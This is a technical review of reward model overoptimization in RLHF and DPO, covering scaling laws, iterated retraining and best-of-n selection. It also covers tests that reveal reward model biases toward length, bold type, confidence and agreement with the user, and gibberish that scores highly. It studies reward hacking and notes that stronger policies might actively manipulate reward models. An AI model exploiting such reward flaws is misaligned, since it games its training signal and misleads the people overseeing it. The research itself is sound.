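$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two curves, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The first formula is a parabola with slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain is back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice as far out. (One of the paper's captions gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak.)

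With coefficients like $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-$n$ wastes compute long before it does serious harm. At these values, the gold reward gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and falls to zero at $d = 5$, or 25 nats. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so best-of-16 reaches 1.8 nats and a gain of 0.99. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. At 60,000 samples the gain is still 1.16, and losing all of it would take roughly 200 billion.

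The formula for reinforcement learning peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and the gain it predicts falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. It cannot be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this but kept the formula because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. The best-of-$n$ formula has better support, because they chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ before running the experiment with $n = 60{,}000$, which it predicted well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

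Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ on both curves, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly depended on proxy size. With $\alpha = 1$, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak of the reinforcement learning curve from 7 nats to 20.

More preference data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Repetition was no substitute for new data. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. (The 2026 scaling law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* comes from the same design.)

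Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B policy because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same.

KL divergence was a poor way to compare optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$, about ten times as much by Lambert's reading of the curves. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

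Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. It is compatible with the large benefit from a penalty in Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's experiment, because a run without a penalty can do equally well if somebody stops it in time.

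Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, since independent normal errors would only slow the reward's rise. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, and the proxy would then keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

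### The same pattern without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested whether DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, still suffers from overoptimization. The experiments used Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on summaries of Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which use the same log-ratios in different losses. IPO pulls the margin between the two answers towards a fixed target, while SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough. The researchers trained each combination of method and model size at seven KL coefficients. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

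For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under loose KL constraints, most of the 6.9B runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not remove the fall in win rates. Similar trends appeared with Gemma 2 2B and on a dialogue dataset.

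Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, which is essentially their best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The win rates therefore confirm the rise and then fall, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better.

The explanation has to differ from the one for RLHF because DPO never samples new answers during training. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equal probability, one annotator prefers A and another prefers B, and nobody compares either with C. The DPO loss depends only on the policy's odds of A against B, and it is lowest when those odds are even. A policy that gives A and B 50% each minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 0.5% each and C 99%. In RLHF the reward model has no data on C either, but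 the KL penalty applies to any answer the policy samples, including C, whereas the log-ratios in DPO cover only the answers in the dataset.

To see whether training drifts this way, the researchers trained small recurrent networks on a single preference pair. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. In the language models, the probability of the preferred answers also fell. Up to a point, win rates improved as this probability fell, so the fall is not by itself a warning sign. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had no discernible relation to the win rate.

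### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If proxies fail on answers unlike their training data, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, train a new proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would predict. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, the coefficients stay the same, and both distances and gains add up. The total is then

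$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\, d \log k$$

The last term, the benefit of retraining, grows without limit as $k$ increases, so the prediction must fail once $k$ is large enough, as the paper notes.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410M policy, proxies of 70M and 160M parameters and a 7B gold model. In each round the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and PPO then optimised a policy against a newly trained proxy. The researchers varied three things:

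| Choice in each round | Options |
|---|---|
| Data for the new proxy | latest round only; all rounds together; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward for the policy | latest proxy; mean or minimum of all proxies; one proxy with averaged weights |
| Starting point of the policy | the original reference policy; the previous round's policy; a blend of the previous round's start and end |

Training each proxy on the data from all rounds and restarting from the reference policy each time worked best. In the first round, the gold reward dropped below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point as long as the policy restarted each time, whichever data the proxy had trained on. Using all the data helped most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. At 70M, combining proxies did not beat using the latest one, though at 160M taking their mean or minimum came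 close to the best method. Gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst. Those policies overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their mean gold reward did not exceed zero in rounds three and four. Results from blending improved steadily on average, but the runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover.

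Gao and colleagues' calculation also starts each round where the previous one stopped, but Wolf and colleagues' result does not quite refute it. The calculation divides a single optimization run into short stages, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps in every round, enough to overshoot the peak each time. A developer who stopped each round early might gain much more by continuing from the previous round's policy.

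The advantage of using all the data may come mostly from having more of it. By round four, the proxy trained on all the data had four times as many comparisons as its rivals, and the proxy trained on a fixed-size sample was only slightly better than the one trained on the latest round alone. The first-round proxy, with about 1,000 comparisons, would also fall below the threshold at which Gao and colleagues' proxies began to beat chance, so the early collapse may be due more to scarce data than to using a single round of RLHF.

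### Choosing among samples at inference time

Best-of-$n$ involves no training, so developers can also apply it to each user's prompt at inference time. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how the gold reward changes as this selection gets stricter. They replace each proxy score with its percentile among the reference policy's answers. The best of $n$ answers by proxy score falls below percentile $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. The expected gold reward therefore depends only on $n$ and the average gold reward at each percentile.

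They prove that, as $n$ grows, the expected gold reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but hacking is only one of these four cases.

The theorem is also too strong as stated, because it allows any bounded gold reward. Suppose the gold reward is 1 between the 50th and 99th percentiles of proxy reward and in the top 0.01%, and 0 everywhere else. The average gold reward is then about 0.93 for best-of-6, about 0.05 for best-of-450 and about 0.99 for best-of-50,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The claim does hold for best-of-$n$ if the average gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. A proxy that is reliable except at the very top would meet this condition.

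The best setting is easy to find because there is a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores and solves for the point where stricter selection stops raising the gold score. It can tune $n$ in best-of-$n$ or $\lambda$ in soft best-of-$n$, which picks among the $n$ answers at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the proxy score. A lower $\lambda$ gives the proxy score less influence. HedgeTune can also tune best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same mean proxy score.

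They first tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, building in an error by hand so that the gold reward fell as the proxy rose in the top few percent. With the error in the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-$n$ got about 10% more gold reward than plain best-of-$n$ from $n \approx 50$ onwards. One would expect a difference at about that point, because the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 50 comes from the top 5% 92% of the time.

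They then trained 44M-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with either no label noise or 25%, and applied them to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, tuning recovered the peak, as expected, since the tuning used gold scores. A developer would need human labels or a stronger judge to do this tuning, and the experiments do not show how many labels would be enough.

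### How far the gold model can be trusted

This design cannot detect errors that the gold model and the proxy share. If both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers raises both scores, and the experiment counts this as an improvement. Gao and colleagues used the same GPT-3 architecture for their proxies and their gold model, and they mention that their results might not transfer because of correlation between reward models. They also say that their set-up cannot capture overoptimisation caused by labels that differ from what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reduces the overlap between the models by pairing a Llama-based gold model with Qwen proxies, but different model families can still share a bias towards long or confident answers.

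One of Gao and colleagues' sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best-of-10 answer was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best-of-30,000 answer was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which it scored at 0.55. The extra sampling improved the answer by the experiment's measure, although most people would surely prefer "A sponge".

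The gold model can also err, because it is a trained network too. A policy 200 nats from its starting point writes answers that are probably unlike any that the gold model's annotators saw, so a steep fall in gold reward at that distance doesn't measure how much people would dislike the answers.

Gold labels are also far more consistent than people's. Gao and colleagues' gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, so its preferences can't be circular, whereas InstructGPT's annotators often disagreed with one another. Later experiments added noise by flipping labels at random. Such errors average out over enough comparisons, but random flips don't reproduce a preference that most annotators share, such as one for confident-sounding answers, which doesn't average out.

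Most of the models are small by current standards:

| Work | Labels from | Proxy | Policy | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model | 3M to 3B | 1.2B and 6B | the same reward model |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | people | none | 1B to 6.9B | GPT-4 |
| Wolf and colleagues | 7B reward model | 70M and 160M | 410M | the same reward model |
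| Khalaf and colleagues (trained proxies) | AlpacaFarm reward model | 44M | 1.4B, sampling only | the same reward model |
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | 70B reward model | 0.6B to 4B | 4B, sampling only | the same reward model |

Increasing model size may change more than the curves' coefficients. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and they caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

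The rise and fall has the best independent support. In the DPO experiments, people supplied the preferences and GPT-4, which was not used in training, graded the outputs. GPT-4 has its own biases, but a fall in win rates graded by GPT-4 cannot come from a quirk of a gold reward model. The same paper cites user studies of overoptimisation in AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback.

Lambert describes a variant from Anthropic that needs no gold model. Researchers split human preference data in half, train a 52B reward model on each half, optimise a policy against one and grade it with the other. This can expose errors specific to one half of the data, but both models learn any biases the annotators share.

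The more detailed results have less support. The findings on how quickly the peak moves with proxy size, which retraining method works best and how much tuned selection helps all come from experiments in which the same reward model defined the preferences and graded the answers.

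## Tests of what fixed reward models respond to

Researchers can look for biases that a gold model and its proxy share by using a finished reward model to score answers whose relative quality they already know or control. This takes much less compute than training a policy.

### Correlating, editing and searching

The simplest test is to score a collection of answers and correlate the scores with some feature, such as word count. A correlation doesn't show that the feature affects the score, because longer answers may also contain more facts, and the reward model may be responding to those. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from two classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, a contrast between words like "always" and words like "never" raised the odds of the associated label tenfold, yet neither classifier relied on it.

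To show that a feature of an answer affects its score, a researcher has to change that feature, keep the rest of the answer fixed and compare the two scores. Any difference is then due to the edit, at least for the reward model and answers tested. Keeping the rest fixed can be hard. A script can remove bold type without changing a word, but making an answer vaguer means rewriting it, usually with a language model that may also change its length or tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) addresses this by using one prompt to make the answer vague and another to make it precise again at roughly the same length, then comparing the two rewrites.

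Researchers can also search for inputs that score far higher than they deserve. A successful search shows that the reward model fails on that input, but not which feature is responsible or how common such inputs are. The search can cover every one-token answer, because a language model's vocabulary has only around 100,000 tokens. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scores every token as an answer to a prompt. There are about 10 billion two-token answers, so searches for longer texts have to use optimisation. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that leading reward models can score gibberish above meaningful reference answers.

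### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7B reward models on three preference datasets. They then sampled eight answers to each prompt and correlated the answers' scores with their lengths:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | human annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
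| Stack | upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | a language model prompted to write better and worse answers | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Oddly, the correlation is highest for WebGPT, whose data favour long answers least. This is partly because a correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, not how much each extra word adds to the score. A reward model whose score was just a tiny bonus per word would have a correlation of 1.

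Singhal and colleagues also tracked each training pair over several passes through the data. The reward models gave the two answers in most pairs similar scores. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one, and when a reward model was confidently wrong, the annotator had usually preferred the shorter answer. So a slight imbalance in the data can become a strong dependence on length if length is the easiest thing to learn. Balancing the lengths in the data does not always remove this dependence, since the correlation on RLCD was still 0.62 afterwards.

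This evidence does not prove that the reward models were wrong. Longer answers often contain more information, and Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate. Establishing a bias requires showing that the reward model scores longer answers higher than shorter ones of equal quality.

One way to test whether a reward model overrates padding is to pad an answer without adding information and ask people to choose between the two versions. Suppose 60% choose the padded one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. A reward model with a gap of 2 overrates padding, because that gap implies that 88% would choose the padded version. Counting how often the reward model scores the padded version higher would not reveal this, because a calibrated model with a gap of 0.41 on every pair would also score it higher every time.

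Another way is to use questions where taste hardly matters. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school maths problems, where a wrong answer shouldn't beat a right one just because the right one is wordy. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words).

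The study tested five reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training pipeline but use different base models. One of these three led the RewardBench 2 accuracy benchmark at the time. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth is an older model from 2023, built on DeBERTa. The table also includes two of the study's other tests, which the following parts explain.

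| Reward model | Correct beats incorrect | Padded correct beats incorrect | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Follows a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
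| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

DeBERTa has the classic length bias. It cannot tell right from wrong here when the answers are of similar length, but padding the right answer makes it win 84% of the time. The four newer reward models have the opposite problem, and padding costs them between 7.5 and 25 points of accuracy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers curated to remove a preference for verbosity. That is plausible, though the experiment doesn't vary the data. A mild penalty for padding may even be what people want, but in these cases it is large enough to make wrong answers win. (If the rewriting introduced mistakes into the padded answers, part of the penalty would be deserved.)

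### Lists, bold type and emojis

It is easier to change an answer's formatting than its length without changing its content. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers containing a given pattern, removed the pattern and compared the two versions, with 200 pairs per pattern. The table shows how often the version with the pattern won, counting ties as half. If the pattern had no effect on the scorer, this figure would be about 50%, give or take 7 points of sampling error.

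| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise model, Llama 3 8B | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr (implicit reward from DPO) | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

Six of the seven reward models favour bold type, most of them overwhelmingly, while some favour emojis and others penalise them. FsfairX has a strong bias against emojis, with a win rate of 15% for them, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as free of emoji bias. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained on data meant to remove several biases, still favours bold type and prefers lists more strongly than FsfairX does.

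These are win rates, so they show that bold type raises the score but not by how much, which matters under a KL penalty.

Some of the bias comes from the labels. In data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from different models, the answers they preferred contained more lists and bold type than those they rejected. GPT-4's labels favoured both more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which people's choices did not.

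Zhang and colleagues then tested how changes to the data affect the reward model. They removed every example with a given formatting pattern from a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the rest, and added back a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the pattern. Without added pairs, the reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. With 0.14% of such pairs (about 100 at most), it preferred them 71.5% of the time, and with 0.7%, 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. So very few examples are enough to create a bias, although these examples isolated formatting unusually well. In ordinary data, formatting differences are mixed with differences in content, so a pair probably provides less information about formatting alone.

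### Expressed confidence

Fein and colleagues compared direct answers with ones that start "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" on four question sets covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last.

All five reward models departed from this. Hedging the correct answer made it lose to an incorrect one more often, by 22.6 points on average. When both answers were wrong, the direct one usually scored higher. On the maths questions, the Llama-based Skywork model chose the hedged wrong answer less than 1% of the time. On one question set, however, the AllenAI model chose the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

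It's not obvious where the hedging penalty comes from. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers preferred by humans and by GPT-4 had an affirmative tone more often than the rejected ones, which may be related. But a cheerful "certainly" is different from a confident claim, and neither work traces the penalty to particular training examples.

### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score, then added the user's own suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models switched to it between 24% and 63% of the time. The suggestion must have caused the switch, since the correct option scored highest without it.

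The questions where the user suggested the correct answer provide a rough check on whether any added sentence would have had this effect. On those questions, the 8B Qwen-based Skywork model kept choosing the correct answer 96% of the time, so general instability probably explains little of its 24% failure rate. DeBERTa chose the user's answer about equally often when it was right (60%) and when it was wrong (63%), so its response to the suggestion barely depended on whether the suggestion was correct.

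This test measures sycophancy only on questions with known answers. It doesn't measure praise, or agreement with a user's opinions or plans.

### Rewording and order

A reward model can also be unreliable without favouring any particular feature. *reWordBench* (2025) transformed the pairs in the RewardBench benchmark in ways that should preserve their meaning, or at least which answer is better. Some of the transformations are specific to code, mathematics or safety prompts. The top reward models on RewardBench were all brittle under small changes of this kind. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which ran the same test on further reward models, describes the transformations as revealing large drops in accuracy. Language models wrote the paraphrases, and only small manual checks support the claim that the meaning stayed the same, so some of the drops may reflect real changes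 in the answers.

A likely reason for the brittleness is that preference data seldom contain two wordings of the same answer, so training does little to teach the reward model to score them alike. Optimisation then favours wordings whose errors raise the score, so the errors don't average out. If rewording shifts the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $s$, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 wordings raises the score by about $1.77s$ on average without improving the answer.

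Fein and colleagues found a related weakness. When the prompt listed several options, accuracy depended on the position of the correct one. DeBERTa did best when the correct option came last, while the newer reward models did better when it came first than when it came last. On multiple-choice maths, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 28 points for DeBERTa and 8 to 17 for the others.

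### Removing a bias from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct these biases without retraining. Their method works on the hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer turns it into a score. They collect states for answers with a feature, such as padding, and for matching answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. The correction removes the part of every state that lies along this direction:

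$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Nearly all the experiments use $\alpha = 1$. If the final layer is linear with weights $w$, the score changes by $-\alpha\,(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$, so the method in effect subtracts a learned measure of the feature from the score. At $\alpha = 1$ the two groups' average scores become exactly equal, because their averages of $h$ differed only along $p$. This holds for the answers used to find $p$, but how well it carries over to other answers has to be measured.

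The correction carried over well to the maths test for most models. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded correct answers rose from 56% to 76%, but DeBERTa's fell from 84% to 47%, in line with its chance-level accuracy on short ones. The hedging penalty shrank to within 4 points of zero for every reward model. Before the correction, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version on almost all general-knowledge questions. Afterwards, it scored the direct version higher on 65% of the questions where it had ranked the correct answer first and 34% of those where it had not. Equal average scores for the two versions would have forced some split, but would not by themselves have tied it to whether the model ranked the correct answer first.

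The results for length are harder to interpret because Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between score and length in two ways. First, they applied the direction found on maths problems to RewardBench 2 and computed the correlation over all prompts together. Second, they found new directions from answers to AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and computed the correlation separately for each prompt, across 64 answers.

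| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all prompts together | AlpacaEval, within each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 → 0.067 | 0.168 → 0.005 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.369 → 0.441 | −0.061 → −0.011 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.267 → 0.305 | 0.134 → 0.087 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.296 → 0.305 | 0.065 → 0.032 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.465 → 0.496 | 0.088 → 0.041 |

On RewardBench 2, the correction sharply reduced the correlation between score and length for DeBERTa, raised it for the AllenAI model and did not change it significantly for the three Skywork models. Fein and colleagues count the rise as a success because the correction was meant to undo a penalty on long answers. But the newer AllenAI and Skywork models already had positive correlations with length before the correction, even though padding lowered their scores in the maths test.

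Long answers in the benchmark may be better, and some prompts may have both longer answers and higher scores. Preference data do not determine the average score for a prompt, so a correlation between length and score across prompts can be weak evidence of how a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. The within-prompt correlations are more relevant to training, and they all moved towards zero.

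The length correction has a less clear effect on the quality of the selected answers. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models barely changed. On AlpacaEval, a comparison that adjusts for length favoured the corrected choices for four reward models and the original choices for the AllenAI model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the correction.

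The correction failed for agreement with the user. On one set of reasoning tasks, it cut how often the 8B Qwen-based Skywork model followed wrong suggestions, from 37% to 16%. But it also cut how often correct suggestions led the model to the right answer on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57% to 17%. A linear classifier did not reliably separate justified from unjustified agreement in the hidden states, so removing one tends to remove the other.

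Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to the style of particular language models as hard to correct. They measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged around 0.1 but reached 0.37 for one combination. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are only correlations, and such text may simply be better.

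### What reward models take from their data

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, study how training produces such shortcuts. They trained a 1B reward model 25 times on different subsets of the same data, with each preference pair included in 20 runs and held out of 5. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability the model gives to the annotator's choice when the pair was in training, minus the average when it was held out. A pair with averages of 0.9 and 0.3 therefore scores 0.6. The reward model learned that pair when trained on it, but would have got it wrong from the other examples alone.

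They did this on two sets of human preferences, PRISM (58,000 pairs) and Community (137,000 pairs), then looked for features of the answers that predict the results. On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour longer, more complex and more compliant answers. When people had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the reward models had to memorise the exception. Memorising an exception improves performance on the training data but leaves the general rule in place, and during RLHF the reward model will mostly apply that rule to the policy's new answers.

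The reward models also learned patterns that came from how the data was collected. PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, and the identity of the model that wrote an answer was one of the strongest predictors. In Community, where one model wrote all the answers to a prompt, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs from users with less formal education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues think the reward models memorised traits of that group.

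Verhoeven and colleagues also found that reward models memorise easy pairs, those where people strongly preferred one answer, although memorising difficult ones would be more useful. The training loss may partly explain this for PRISM, because it used the strength of each preference, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the loss did not use it. Features related to sycophancy explained little in either dataset, so the agreement bias has no simple origin in these data. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that all these results are associations. The estimates are also noisy because they rely on five held-out runs per pair, although a smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

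Test data can also contain shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns as short pieces of code, then ran the code on RewardBench 2 to find patterns that predicted which answer was preferred. They kept only the patterns that also did so on a held-out part of the data. Length and formatting predicted the rejected answers in the benchmark's Focus section, and markdown headers were predictive in Factuality. In Precise Instruction Following, they kept none of the 95 candidate patterns.

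In the Safety part of RewardBench 2, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and predicted the label every time. This probably shouldn't count as a shortcut, since refusing is often the right answer to a dangerous request. More importantly, Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward model on these patterns. Their method includes an editing test, but they applied it only to text classifiers. Nine of ten patterns found in the data affected one classifier and only six affected another, so the RewardBench 2 patterns are best treated as candidates for testing.

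### What reward models take from pretraining

A reward model can inherit bias from the language model it starts out as, as well as learn it from preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares reward models built on Llama with ones built on Gemma. Each reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer, and the paper uses word lists from psychology to measure which values the high-scoring words express. These values differ between the two groups, and the differences match those in the probabilities that the underlying language models give to the same words. The match appears in the instruction-tuned language models and can be traced back to the pretrained ones.

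That match alone could be a coincidence of how developers trained the public reward models, so the researchers trained their own on different base models, controlling the source and amount of preference data. The differences appeared again, which is evidence that the base model causes them. Cleaning the preference data may therefore not be enough to remove a bias. However, policies normally write much more than the one-word answers tested here, and the differences may not be as large in full answers.

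### Flaws that a policy may never find

A flaw in a fixed reward model only matters for training if the policy can reach it. Bold type, for example, is easy to reach. If 30% of the reference policy's answers already contain it, a bonus of about 0.04 points at $\beta = 0.05$ is enough for the optimal policy to use it in half of its answers. By contrast, a particular meaningless string of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in 100,000 under the reference policy, would need an advantage of about 58 points to make up half of the optimal policy's output. In practice, a policy would almost certainly never sample the string, so training would never reinforce it.

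Tests of fixed reward models therefore measure how large an error is, but not how easy it is to find. They also cover only features that someone thought to test or that a search happened to find, and a policy in training can come across others.

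## Do benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained model?

Tests for single flaws don't produce an overall ranking of reward models, and training a policy with each of a dozen candidates is impractical, so most developers look at benchmarks. Each benchmark item has a prompt, one better answer and one or more worse ones. The reward model scores all the answers, and its accuracy is the share of items in which the better answer scores highest.

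Researchers test whether benchmark accuracy predicts policy quality by training a policy with each of several reward models, keeping the other settings fixed, and correlating the two. Each data point requires a full training run, so these studies have few of them. With nine points, a correlation below about 0.67 isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### RewardBench and a test with real voters

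RewardBench (Lambert and others, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer, in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). Lambert and others left open how well the scores would predict the results of RLHF. Frick, Li and colleagues studied that question with human voters in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024).

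One experiment used nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each scored 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the top-scoring answer and another of random rank formed a preference pair, and each reward model's pairs were used to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes over six days in blind comparisons of the nine resulting models and three unmodified Llama models.

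The choice of reward model made a modest difference. The best of the nine trained models was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, which on the Arena's scale means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was rated 1178 before this training. Four of the trained models were rated slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings, so among top reward models, higher scores tended to go with slightly worse policies. This correlation could easily have arisen by chance, because there were only nine models and their scores varied little, as Frick and colleagues had picked them partly for their high scores. It is safer to conclude that RewardBench no longer distinguished between the best reward models than that high scores do harm.

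Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that programs can mark as correct or incorrect. Plain accuracy on the human votes best predicted the trained models' Arena ratings, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and those ratings. A reward model's ability to rank 20 well-known language models correctly had almost no relation to the ratings. Its accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted them better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because training can exploit any weak area.

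With nine points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The real uncertainty is greater, because the researchers compared dozens of combinations of metric and prompt category with the same nine outcomes, and 0.77 stands out among them. Such correlations can also depend heavily on one model. In the half with checkable answers, the published averages for the nine reward models have a correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, which falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. In the human half, Arena votes supply both the predictor and the outcome, so any taste that Arena users share, such as one for neat formatting, raises the correlation.

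DPO is also a lenient test of a reward model, because the training does not search for responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

### Holding style constant

RM-Bench, also from 2024, tries to separate a reward model's ability to recognize correct answers from its preference for certain styles. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark is built. GPT-4o supplies a correct and an incorrect answer, and each comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting. The score is the average over all nine pairings of a correct version with an incorrect one.

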